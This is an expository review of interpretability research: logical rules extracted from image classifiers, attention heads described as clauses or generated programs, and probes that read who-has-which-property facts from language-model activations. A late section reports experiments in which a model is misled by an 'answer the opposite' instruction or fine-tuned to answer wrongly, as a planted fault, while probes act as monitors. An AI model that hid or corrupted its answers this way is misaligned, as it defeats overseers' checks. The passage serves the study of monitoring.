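Anyone who knows how the scrambled faces came about could have written the VGG16 rule without examining a network. Its fidelity would still have been high, because a description and a network that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree:

fidelity ≥ 1 − (error rate of the rule) − (error rate of the network)

A rule that classifies every picture correctly has a fidelity equal to the network's accuracy, here more than 99 per cent, whatever the network computes internally. Similarly, a rule that closely matches one accurate network must also closely match another accurate network on the same pictures. The rule Aleph learned from VGG16 differs from VGG16 on 8 of the 1,998 pictures, and VGG16 and AlexNet each misclassify at most 19, since both are more than 99 per cent accurate. The rule can therefore differ from AlexNet on at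 most 8 + 19 + 19 = 46 pictures, so its fidelity to AlexNet is at least 97.6 per cent.

One remedy is to compare an explanation with a simple alternative. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score relative to a reference predictor:

skill = 1 − D(explanation, network) / D(reference, network)

D is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. For yes/no answers, D is the share of pictures on which the two sets differ. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means the explanation is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse.

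The skill of the face rules depends on the reference. If the reference is "every picture is a face", AlexNet's rule has a skill of about 0.98. Its skill is zero at best when the reference is the correct labels, because they differ from AlexNet's answers on at most 19 pictures and the rule differs from those answers on exactly 19. For the other two networks, the skill against the correct labels would depend on their exact numbers of errors, which Rabold and colleagues do not report.

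The networks' accuracy shows that their answers depend on the arrangement of the parts, since the two kinds of picture are designed to differ in nothing else. It doesn't show how they detect the arrangement. A network could compare the positions of the nose and mouth, as the rule does. It could also check for a nose in the middle of the picture and a mouth near the bottom, without comparing any two parts. This second method would suit VGG16, whose final layers have separate weights for each region of the picture. ResNeXt-50 averages each feature over the whole picture before its last layer, so it must take position into account earlier. Aleph learned the same rule for both networks despite this difference.

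Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example where this ambiguity matters. A program predicts from age and criminal history whether a person will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation that uses race may reproduce the predictions well even though the program never uses race. Rudin suggests calling such approximations summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

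Networks with similar accuracy can work differently. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined networks that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. Two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, averaged 85.4 and 86.4 per cent accuracy on 49 datasets. A weighted vote among the labelled rows reproduces TabPFNv2's answers well. The simple rule that best reproduces TabICLv2's answers assigns each new row to the class with the nearest average representation. Swapping the two rules lowered accuracy by 33 points for TabPFNv2 and 40 for TabICLv2.

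Their standard for a faithful rule also goes beyond fidelity, since the rule must match the network's probabilities, accuracy and individual answers, and must still hold under an intervention that preserves only the components it names. Rabold and colleagues measured agreement in answers and did not intervene on the networks. Their detectors recover the positions of the parts from the activations, but the relation `top_of` is calculated outside the network, and the experiment does not show that the network computes it.

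Testing a network on new pictures could distinguish some of the possible mechanisms. Moving an entire face towards the top of the picture would take the parts out of their usual places but keep their positions relative to each other. A network that compares the positions of parts should still recognise the face, while one that checks for parts in fixed places should fail.

### Exchanging parts of a picture

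LIME-Aleph, an earlier system from the same group that explains one prediction at a time, made changes of this kind. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2018) combined Aleph with LIME, which hides patches of a picture to find out which ones matter for the answer. People still had to define the visual concepts for that version. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) extracted the patches, their colours and their spatial relations automatically.

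They tested the system on small pictures of coloured squares on a grid. In one experiment, a network had learned to recognise pictures with a green square to the left of a blue one. For a single picture, LIME-Aleph works as follows:

1. LIME selects the most important grid cells, in this case three.
2. The system lists the spatial relations between the cells. For each relation, it exchanges the two cells in the picture and runs the network again.
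3. If the network's score stays at 0.8 or more, the altered picture becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
4. Aleph learns a rule from the original and the altered pictures.

Aleph learned the intended rule from three positive and four negative examples, all from one picture. In the second, less successful experiment, a "tower" had a blue square at the bottom with a green and a cyan square on top, in either order. With three selected cells, Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square be directly on top of something, and it was correct for 9 of the 11 examples. With four cells, the rule required the cyan square to be above a blue one. Both conditions hold for every tower, but also for many other pictures.

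Although its rules were weak, LIME-Aleph tests relations more directly than the face experiment does. Swapping two cells leaves all the parts in the picture, so a change in the classifier's answer must come from the new arrangement. Because LIME-Aleph alters only the input, it can show that the arrangement affects the answer, but not which components of the network are responsible.

### Removing concepts from the network

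Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, intervened inside the network. Their system, CoReX, also removes the need for a prepared list of parts by treating each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every place in the picture, and VGG16 has 512 of them in that layer.

CoReX works backwards from the network's output and divides the score for a class among the filters. Each filter receives a positive or negative share, called its relevance, together with the region of the picture where that share arises. CoReX keeps the filters with high relevance, outlines their regions, computes relations between the outlines and passes the results to Aleph. Once a person has named the filters, a rule for teapots might be:

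```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A,spout), pos(A,handle)).
```

Under this rule, A is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle and both parts count in favour of "teapot". The rule fits only teapots that face right.

CoReX found no single, simple rule for the face pictures. Its rules for 500 test pictures use 31 filters, and the broadest rule, which requires filter 282 to be above filter 396, covers only 62 of the 250 faces. Popper, a newer ILP system that tolerates errors and penalises long rules, reached a fidelity of only 85 to 89 per cent on these pictures. The short rule for VGG16 therefore depended heavily on the three concepts that people had chosen for it.

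Finzel and colleagues tested their rules by first setting the filters with low relevance to zero, and then also those that occur in the rules. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The table covers five of their ten experiments. Its second column is calculated from their counts of the network's errors.

| Pictures | Fidelity of the correct labels | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without low-relevance filters | F1 without rule filters as well |
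|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, training | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Faces, test | 100% | 99.8% | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, test | 85.8% | 99.8% | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 97.6% | 99.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumours and healthy tissue, training | 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The effect is large for faces. Removing 162 low-relevance filters left the test score unchanged, while removing 31 more reduced it from 0.992 to 0.669. A network that classified every picture as a face would score 0.667 on a balanced test set, so the altered network may have almost entirely lost the ability to tell faces from other pictures. The effect is small for women and men and absent for teapots. The strong support that Finzel and colleagues report for their hypothesis therefore comes mainly from the faces.

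Even there, the test shows that the filters matter but leaves open whether the rules describe how the network combines them. Most of the rule filters rank high in relevance, so removing them might do damage regardless of which rules they occur in. Finzel and colleagues compare them only with filters of low relevance. A fairer control would remove equally relevant filters that occur in no rule.

They changed relations only in the logical description, by preventing Aleph from using certain conditions, and never removed a relation from the network itself. In one example, they excluded a concept that had picked up an artefact at the border of a picture. Aleph then found other rules that covered all the previous examples except the picture with the artefact. This helps clean up an explanation, but it also shows that several sets of rules can fit the same network almost equally well. To test a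 relation, one could swap the activations for the nose and the mouth within a layer, so that both parts remain present but in the wrong places.

The fidelity figures also need careful interpretation. On the face pictures, the correct labels agree with the network's output at least as often as the rules do. The classifier for women and men is more informative because it made 57 errors on 400 test pictures, and the rules reproduce nearly all of those errors. However, Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured fidelity on the same pictures Aleph learned from. In the face test, Aleph could choose from 350 filters, which form more than 122,000 ordered pairs for each relation, so some rules would fit by chance. The relevance shares also add up to the network's score, so their signs already contain information about the answer the rules are supposed to predict.

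Such explanations may still help people. Four bird experts ranked explanations of a network that distinguished similar species, and preferred a combination of highlighted regions and verbal rules to either alone. They agreed fairly well about sparrows but much less about blackbirds.

### Replacing part of the network with rules

Later work in this line partly replaces the network with rules instead of explaining it. *HyDI* (Flügel and Mossakowski, 2026) assigns molecules to classes in ChEBI, a large hierarchy of chemical substances. It uses a neural network for the broad classes. For each of the 825 most specific classes, it uses either the network or a rule learned by Popper, whichever did better on validation data. Rules matched or outperformed the network for 314 of these classes.

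Popper learns the rules from the molecules and their correct classes, not from the network's outputs. Flügel and Mossakowski accept that the rules therefore give no information about the network's inner workings. However, fidelity to the network is not a concern at this step, because the rule itself makes the decision.

Chemistry suits the approach because a molecule already consists of parts and relations, namely atoms and bonds, so there is no need for detectors. The rule for pyrazoles, a class of ring-shaped molecules, is short:

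```
pyrazole(M) :- has_atom(M,A), n(A), aromatic_bond(A,B), n(B).
```

The rule requires two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond. Pyrazole and imidazole both consist of three carbon, four hydrogen and two nitrogen atoms, but in imidazole a carbon atom separates the two nitrogens. As with the faces, a list of parts cannot distinguish the two molecules.

Averaged over all 1,808 classes, the rules lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.737 for the network alone to 0.731. The score fell much more, from 0.674 to 0.481, for 24 classes that used one of the three settings for Popper. Flügel and Mossakowski attribute this partly to validation sets with only two or three positive examples, and partly to a vocabulary that lacks the necessary concepts. For example, diterpenes have 20 carbon atoms, and the rules cannot feasibly express a count that high.

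HyDI's explanations are also incomplete. The pyrazole rule applies only to molecules in the broader class of diazoles, and the network predicts which molecules are in that class. The explanation for a particular molecule therefore lists "is a diazole" as a condition marked not verified.

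## Attention heads written as rules and short programs

A language model receives text as an ordered sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Logical rules describing a transformer's attention heads can therefore refer directly to tokens and their positions.

### How an attention head works

At each layer, a transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the text. An attention head moves information between these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides a head's work into two parts that can be studied separately.

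The first part determines which positions look at which. The head multiplies the vector xᵢ of the current token by a weight matrix to get a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. It multiplies the vectors of this token and all earlier ones by another matrix to get keys, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well a query matches a key, and a function called softmax turns the matches into attention weights (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

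Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others.

The second part determines what the head moves. It multiplies each vector by a third matrix to get a value, averages the values according to the attention weights, and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix:

outputᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ)

W_V and W_O do not affect the head's own attention weights, so two heads can attend to the same positions and move different information.

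"Position i attends to position j" relates two positions, so it needs a predicate with two arguments. A clause about such pairs applies to texts of any length.

### A previous-token head in three notations

Some heads mostly look at the token just before the current one. Two clauses describe this behaviour:

```
attends(I,J) :- next(J,I).
attends(I,I) :- first(I).
```

Here `next(J,I)` means that token I comes directly after token J. The second clause covers the first token, which can only look at itself. A short Python program expresses the same rule:

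```
def previous_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i-1] = 1
    return A
```

For the five tokens of "The cat sat down.", an invented head of this kind might have the attention weights on the left. The program returns the matrix on the right. Each row shows which tokens one token attends to.

```
        head                            program
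        The   cat   sat   down  .       The   cat   sat   down  .
The     1.0                             1
cat     0.9   0.1                       1     0
sat     0.1   0.8   0.1                 0     1     0
down    0.1   0.1   0.7   0.1           0     0     1     0
.       0.2   0.0   0.1   0.6   0.1     0     0     0     1     0
```

Intersection over union, which measured the overlap of image regions in the face experiment, also works for such matrices. It is the sum of the smaller entry in each corresponding pair, divided by the sum of the larger entry in each pair. The smaller entries add up to 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 4.0 and the larger ones to 6.0, so the overlap is 4.0 / 6.0 = 0.67. A program that always attends to the first token would score 2.3 / 7.7 = 0.30.

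If a program puts a share s of the attention in the right place, the overlap is s / (2 − s), which is less than s for any partial match. The previous-token program has s = 0.8, so its overlap is about 0.67. An overlap of 0.75 requires an s of about 0.86.

### Rules read from the weights

In a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, one can calculate from the weights alone how strongly any token attends to any other, and how this changes the prediction of the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting patterns skip-trigrams. In one of their examples, "keep … in → mind", the next token is more likely to be "mind" if the current token is "in" and "keep" occurred earlier.

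Such rules are not fully independent of each other. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because where the head attends depends on "keep" and the current token, while its effect on the prediction depends only on "keep" and the predicted token. Listing only the two sensible rules would therefore misdescribe the head.

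In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from tokens to features. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They found features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary for the heads' inputs has 24,576 features, and the one for each head's output has 2,048.

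For an output feature u, they calculate two scores from the weights, where d is the direction of an input feature:

- value-score(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u, which shows how much feature k promotes u when the head moves it;
- attn-score(q,k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ, which shows how strongly a token with feature q looks at a token with feature k.

If both scores are high, they produce a skip-gram rule, [k] … [q] → u. The paper's illustration is "Vancouver … speaks → English", or as a clause:

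```
say_english(T) :- speaks(T), before(S,T), vancouver(S).
```

For example, one feature in GPT-2's first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Its value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score from "then" to "If" is 0.132.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on a small set of training texts.

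### Absence and counting

An absence rule describes a token that prevents a feature from becoming active. One feature in GPT-2 is active at "com" after "://", as in many web addresses, but not if the text contains "twitter". The token "twitter" receives more attention than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), and its value score is slightly negative (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://").

A token with such a small negative score can still matter because the softmax lets it draw attention away from other tokens. Suppose that the exponentials in the formula are 6 for "://", 9 for "twitter" and 4 for all other tokens together, and that the other tokens have no effect on the feature. Without "twitter", the head gives "://" a weight of 6/10 and the feature receives 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071. With "twitter", the weight of "://" falls to 6/19 and the feature receives 0.038 − 0.003 = 0.034, after rounding. About nine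 tenths of the drop comes from the attention that "twitter" draws away from "://", and about a tenth comes from its negative score.

As a clause, an absence rule needs a negated condition:

```
web_address(T) :- com(T), before(S,T), slashes(S), not distracted(T).
distracted(T) :- before(R,T), twitter(R).
```

Texts that activate a feature rarely reveal such a condition, since the decisive token is missing from them. Friedman and colleagues searched the weights for distracting features and found candidates for a quarter to a third of first-layer features, depending on which of their figures one uses, and for most features across all layers. In actual text, 5 to 25 per cent of examples that match a skip-gram pattern also contain the distractor. They tested first-layer distractors by inserting the distracting word one to four times at the start of texts, and the feature's average activation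 fell with each copy.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A head can count occurrences by dividing its attention between the word and the first token of the text. If the exponentiated attention score is 1 for each "games" and 4 for the first token, one occurrence receives 1/5 of the attention and four occurrences together receive 4/8. When one pattern promotes an output and another suppresses it, the outcome can depend on which pattern is more frequent.

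### How well the rules predict activations

Friedman and colleagues tested only the skip-gram rules systematically. For 100 features per head, they used a list of rules to predict whether the feature was active at a given token, predicting "active" if any rule on the list matched. Precision is the share of "active" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predicted.

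They varied the length of the lists from about ten to 1,000 pairs. Adding a rule never removes matches, so recall can only rise as a list grows, while precision can fall. Overall, the approximation improved with more rules, and around 100 were enough to describe a majority of features well. Compared with ranking pairs by the product of scores, ranking them by sensitivity gave higher recall with fewer rules but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had worse results.

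The choice of examples makes precision higher than it would be in ordinary use. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most, and the negative examples were random texts that did not activate it. A random text is unlikely to contain "://", "com" and "twitter" together, so a list that lacks the exception for "twitter" loses little precision. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall.

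A list of 100 skip-gram rules is also less relational than its notation makes it look, because each rule just combines a property of the current token with a property of some earlier token. A table could hold everything needed to apply the rules without recording pairs of tokens. It would have one set of columns for "the current token has feature q" and another for "an earlier token had feature k".

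### Feed-forward layers

The rules refer directly to words only in the first layer, because later heads read features that earlier layers have computed. In a transformer made only of attention layers, one could replace each of these features with the rules that produce it, which would give longer patterns such as [a] … [b] … [c] → d. GPT-2, like most transformers, also has feed-forward layers, which pass the vector at each position through a large set of neurons. Friedman and colleagues suggest ignoring these layers, which yields descriptions that are "approximate (but incomplete)".

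Suppose an earlier head copies "New" to the position of "York", and a feed-forward layer activates the feature "New York" only if both are present. In rules that ignore the layer, this condition would be lost, and "New" and "York" would count as two separate pieces of evidence.

The precision and recall results do not measure this loss, because they take the features at each layer as given. They measure how well rules connect one layer's features with a head's output, but a person still has to work out what many of those features mean, usually from examples.

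The method also assumes that the same feature attracts a head's attention and supplies the content it moves. This assumption is often wrong. For example, if an output feature is active whenever the previous token is an adjective, position determines where the head attends, and the word's meaning determines what it moves.

### A head that finds the foreign city

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 whose behaviour is harder to reduce to separate properties of two tokens. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say that all of them are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. A clause can express the pattern with background knowledge about geography:

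```
attends(C,X) :- country(C), city(X), not located_in(X,C).
```

The description needs the relation `located_in` as well as the facts that C is a country and X is a city. Without it, a list of rules would need an entry for each combination of country and city. The network stores which cities are in which countries in its weights. Luger and colleagues compared the directions of queries and keys, using a similarity that ranges from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 to the keys of its own cities and +0.01 to those of other cities.

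The clause describes only part of what the head does. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written Zambian features into that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. This resembles the rule for cities, but a rule about words would miss it because the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia.

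The same model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and another of its heads attends from the second part back to the first. Examples suggested that this rule held for all years from 1000 to 1999, but testing every year in a fixed sentence showed that the head attends strongly only up to 1986. The head also links the parts of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one, so a complete description would need at least three unrelated rules.

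### Programs written by a language model

Friedman and colleagues start from the weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, start from examples of where a head looks and ask another language model to write a program that reproduces them. The method has four steps:

1. They run the model on texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention weights.
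2. They summarise the strongest weights in a prompt and ask a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that predicts the head's whole attention matrix from the text alone.
3. They run the function, show the language model its best and worst predictions, and ask for a revision.
4. They keep whichever version fits better on texts that the language model has not seen.

The search covers a much wider range of descriptions than Aleph's clauses can express, since a program can contain loops, exceptions and graded weights. Programs may also call spaCy, a language-processing library that identifies the grammatical role of each word. Like the background knowledge in ILP, such tools determine which descriptions are easy to express. For example, a program that looks for a verb's subject can be short because spaCy parses the sentence.

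In the first version of the paper, Hayes and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 programs reproduce the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B with an average overlap above 75 per cent. The three models have 1,520 heads, so many heads share a program. In the revised version, they add BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and count one program for each of 1,664 heads. The programs came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150 to produce.

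The revised version makes a more cautious claim about the fit, and its main figure is a median overlap of up to 70 per cent. It reports average overlaps of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama-3B, but its appendix gives 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 for TinyLlama. The fit is worse for BERT's heads than for those of the other models.

All these averages use the best program in the whole collection for each head, which is usually not the one the language model wrote for that head. In TinyLlama, another program fitted better for 99.9 per cent of heads. The average overlap was 28 per cent with the head's own program and 67 per cent with the best one. The collection therefore works more like a catalogue of common attention patterns than a set of explanations of individual heads. For example, many of GPT-2's heads match programs that put most attention on the first token.

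### Replacing heads with programs

Researchers can intervene directly in a running model by replacing part of a head's computation with a program. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention weights of selected heads with the programs' output, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

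According to the first version, replacing 25 per cent of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16 per cent across the three models, for example from 10 to 11.6. The revised version gives 16 per cent as the lowest increase. Programs with greater overlap did less damage, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy did not fall significantly until more than 30 to 40 per cent of the heads were replaced. But each set had only 200 questions, so each measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points.

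Comparison with other replacements shows that the choice of program matters. When Hayes and colleagues gave a quarter of TinyLlama's heads programs from the wrong category, the model correctly answered 25.5 per cent of the four-option science questions in SciQ, which is no better than guessing.

Deleting the heads is a stricter baseline. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than deleting them, probably because many heads are often idle. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move must still put its weight somewhere, commonly on the first token. A program can easily reproduce this pattern, so such heads are among the first to be replaced, but removing them also does little harm.

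A model can also keep much of its ability when its attention weights do not depend on the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's weights with their average over many texts, so that the head used the same matrix for every sentence. They tested BERT and two related models, with a small classifier trained on top. Replacing all the heads lowered performance by 8 per cent on average, and replacing half of them usually made little difference. The stronger models lost more performance from the replacement.

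These averages still work better than deleting the heads. In one of the models, RoBERTa, the score for finding names in text was 0.92 with the original attention, 0.89 with the averages and 0.57 with all the heads deleted. A convincing test of a program would compare it with both deletion and the head's own average matrix. For example, a program that links each verb to its subject should do better than the average matrix on sentences where the subject is in an unusual place.

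Even a program that passed this test would describe only the head's attention pattern. Hayes and colleagues replace the attention matrix but keep the original W_V and W_O, so these learned weights still determine what information the head moves. If every head had a perfect program, the model would still contain these weights and its feed-forward layers. Attempts to rewrite whole transformers as programs have to replace these parts too.

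Attending to the same position can serve several purposes at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simpler pieces, many of which span several heads. They found that the model's previous-token behaviour moves information through non-overlapping channels. The clause `attends(I,J) :- next(J,I)` is the same for all of these channels.

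A head can also change the information it moves. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a few heads that help a model produce opposites. They carry information from position 5 of a text to position 8, and their values and outputs turn the representation of "large" into that of "small". A program for their attention weights would specify only that position 8 attends to position 5, so it would fit just as well if the heads copied "large" unchanged.

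## Reading statements about who has which property from activations

Attention heads move information between tokens, so the activations at one token can hold facts that depend on the rest of the text. Take the sentence "Greg lives in Italy and Carol lives in France", and then swap the two countries. Both versions mention the same two people and the same two countries. A feature list with one entry for each of these four concepts is therefore identical for both, just as the list of parts was identical for normal and scrambled faces. Logical facts keep the two versions apart:

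```
lives_in(greg, italy).     lives_in(carol, france).    % original
lives_in(greg, france).    lives_in(carol, italy).     % swapped
```

The binding problem is the problem of keeping track of which concepts belong together. A language model must solve it somehow, because it can usually answer "Where does Greg live?" correctly for either version.

### Detecting words and pairing them

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, took an early step towards reading such facts from activations, using texts about small worlds of beakers, chests and keys. They wrote each candidate statement as a sentence, such as "the key is in the chest", and encoded it with the language model. They then trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the statement was true. This method needs a list of complete statements to test.

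*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead assembles statements from their parts. The texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. With 60 names and a total of 71 countries, occupations and foods, there are 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible statements, but the method needs only detectors for 131 words and a way to pair names with attributes.

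The detectors use one vector per word. Feng and colleagues compute it by averaging the activations that represent the word in the training texts and subtracting the average for its category. A token counts as "Italy" if its activation has a higher dot product with the vector for Italy than with any other country's vector, and that product exceeds a threshold.

The pairing relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the word and a part for the binding:

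z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₁  z(Italy) = f(Italy) + b′₁

z(Carol) = f(Carol) + b₂  z(France) = f(France) + b′₂

If a researcher exchanges b₁ and b₂, the model answers as if Greg lived in France. Feng and colleagues looked for the directions in which these binding parts lie, which they call the binding subspace:

1. They took texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and moved the binding parts of the two names to their midpoint, and likewise those of the two countries. The model could then only guess who lived where, so the probability of the correct answer was about 0.5.
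2. They considered adding a small vector x to John's activation and y to Spain's, and subtracting the same vectors from Mary's and Singapore's.
3. They calculated which combinations of x and y made the correct answer more likely again. With F(x,y) as the probability of the correct answer, this gives the matrix of second derivatives H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF.
4. They kept the 50 strongest directions of this matrix, out of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activations.

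Two tokens have a high binding similarity if their activations agree in these 50 directions. The probe assigns each country, occupation or food to the name with the highest similarity. For countries, one clause describes the procedure:

```
lives_in(P,C) :- name_at(I,P), country_at(J,C), best_match(J,I).
```

Here `best_match(J,I)` means that token I is the most similar to token J of all the tokens with a name. The variables let the same clause cover all 960 pairs of a name and a country.

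In texts about three people, Feng and colleagues also swapped only the part of two people's activations that lies in the subspace, and the model's answers about those two people swapped too. This also worked for the third person, although the subspace had been calculated from texts about only two people. Swapping activations in random subspaces of any size could not swap the bindings without also swapping the names themselves.

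### How accurate the statements are

The model was Tulu-2-13b, an open model based on Llama 2. Feng and colleagues trained the detectors on sentences from a fixed template, then tested the probes on short stories with the same facts and their Spanish translations. However, they used some of the harder texts to set the detection thresholds.

For comparison, they also asked the model about each person. They scored both methods by exact match and by the Jaccard index. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contained all six true statements and no others. The Jaccard index, or intersection over union, is the number of statements in both the output and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a probe outputs six statements and five are right, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

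| Texts | Model's answers: exact match | Model's answers: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Template, misleading instruction | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 6% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
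| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

A probe that detects every word but pairs only half of them correctly gets three of six statements right, for a Jaccard index of 3/9 = 0.33. Feng and colleagues got 0.33 on the template texts when they replaced the binding subspace with a random one, so the subspace accounts for the rise from 0.33 to 0.99. Many of the remaining errors in Spanish come from the detectors, since the food detector found the right set of foods in only 58 per cent of the stories.

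Unusual word order also causes errors. One set of texts introduces two friends, Alice and Bob, then gives the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in 44 per cent of these texts, compared with 25 per cent for random pairing. In most of the errors, the probes assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76 per cent. In texts about three people, the similarity did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

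### When the model's answers are wrong

The last four rows of the table cover two attempts to make the model answer wrongly. In the first, Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. This made the model's answers much worse but barely changed the probes' accuracy. In the second, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might to plant a hidden fault. Every answer was then wrong, but the probes still had a Jaccard index of 0.68, which corresponds to slightly fewer than five correct statements out of six. The probes got the whole list right for only 9 per cent of texts, so a monitor of this kind would usually make at least one error per text.

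As with other probes, this shows that the correct information was present, but not that the model used it when answering. The probes read the activations at the words of the text, before any question appears. A separate program that extracted facts directly from the text would also have been unaffected by the instruction and the faulty training.

A third test, on gender bias, gives better evidence that the probes depend on how the model processes the text. In one example, the text says that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the one in Canada is female. When asked the CEO's gender, the model often gives the stereotypical answer. Feng and colleagues compared the binding similarity between "CEO" and each of the words "male" and "female". This method was less biased than the model's answers but still did worse when the text contradicted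 the stereotype, so the bias seems to affect the binding as well as the answer.

### A grid of people and relations

Propositional probes output `lives_in` whenever they find a country, without reading the relation itself, because each kind of word in the experiment goes with exactly one relation. For the sentence "Greg was born in Italy and lives in France", they would output the incorrect `lives_in(greg, italy)` as well as `lives_in(greg, france)`.

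*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts in which this shortcut fails. A typical story describes three people and names four cities for each: the one where they were born, the one where they live, one they love and one they dislike. The other four domains concern jobs, countries, objects and relationships between people. Dai and colleagues numbered the people and relations in the order they are introduced, so each of the 12 cities has a pair of numbers. If Jose is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation, his home city has the pair (2, 2).

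They then used partial least squares, a method that finds the few directions along which activations vary most closely with given target numbers. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly in all five domains. In a plot of the two main directions, the cities form a rough grid, with one cell for each person-relation pair.

R² measures the quality of the prediction. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. R² stayed around 0.95 across 13 patterns in which different people had different relations. It was around 0.8 when Dai and colleagues learned the directions from the original texts and applied them to versions with some facts reordered or removed, or the reverse.

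The causal test used questions that do not name the relation, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. Moving the activation of "Perm" one step along the relation direction should make the model favour the city linked to Jose by the next relation instead. In both models, these shifts consistently lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted one. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace also reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them within a random subspace had little or no effect. Dai and colleagues searched for a suitable strength for the shifts and measured changes in scores, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often the model's final answer changed.

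They also repeated the gender test on Tulu-2-13b. The first two rows below are their estimates from the bar charts of Feng and colleagues.

| Method | Text matches the stereotype | Text contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 100% | 56% |
| Binding similarity | 93% | 83% |
| Grid of cells | 95% | 94% |

The comparison probably favours the grid, because Dai and colleagues learned its directions from labelled examples that apparently used the same template with different words, whereas the binding subspace came from simple sentences about where people live.

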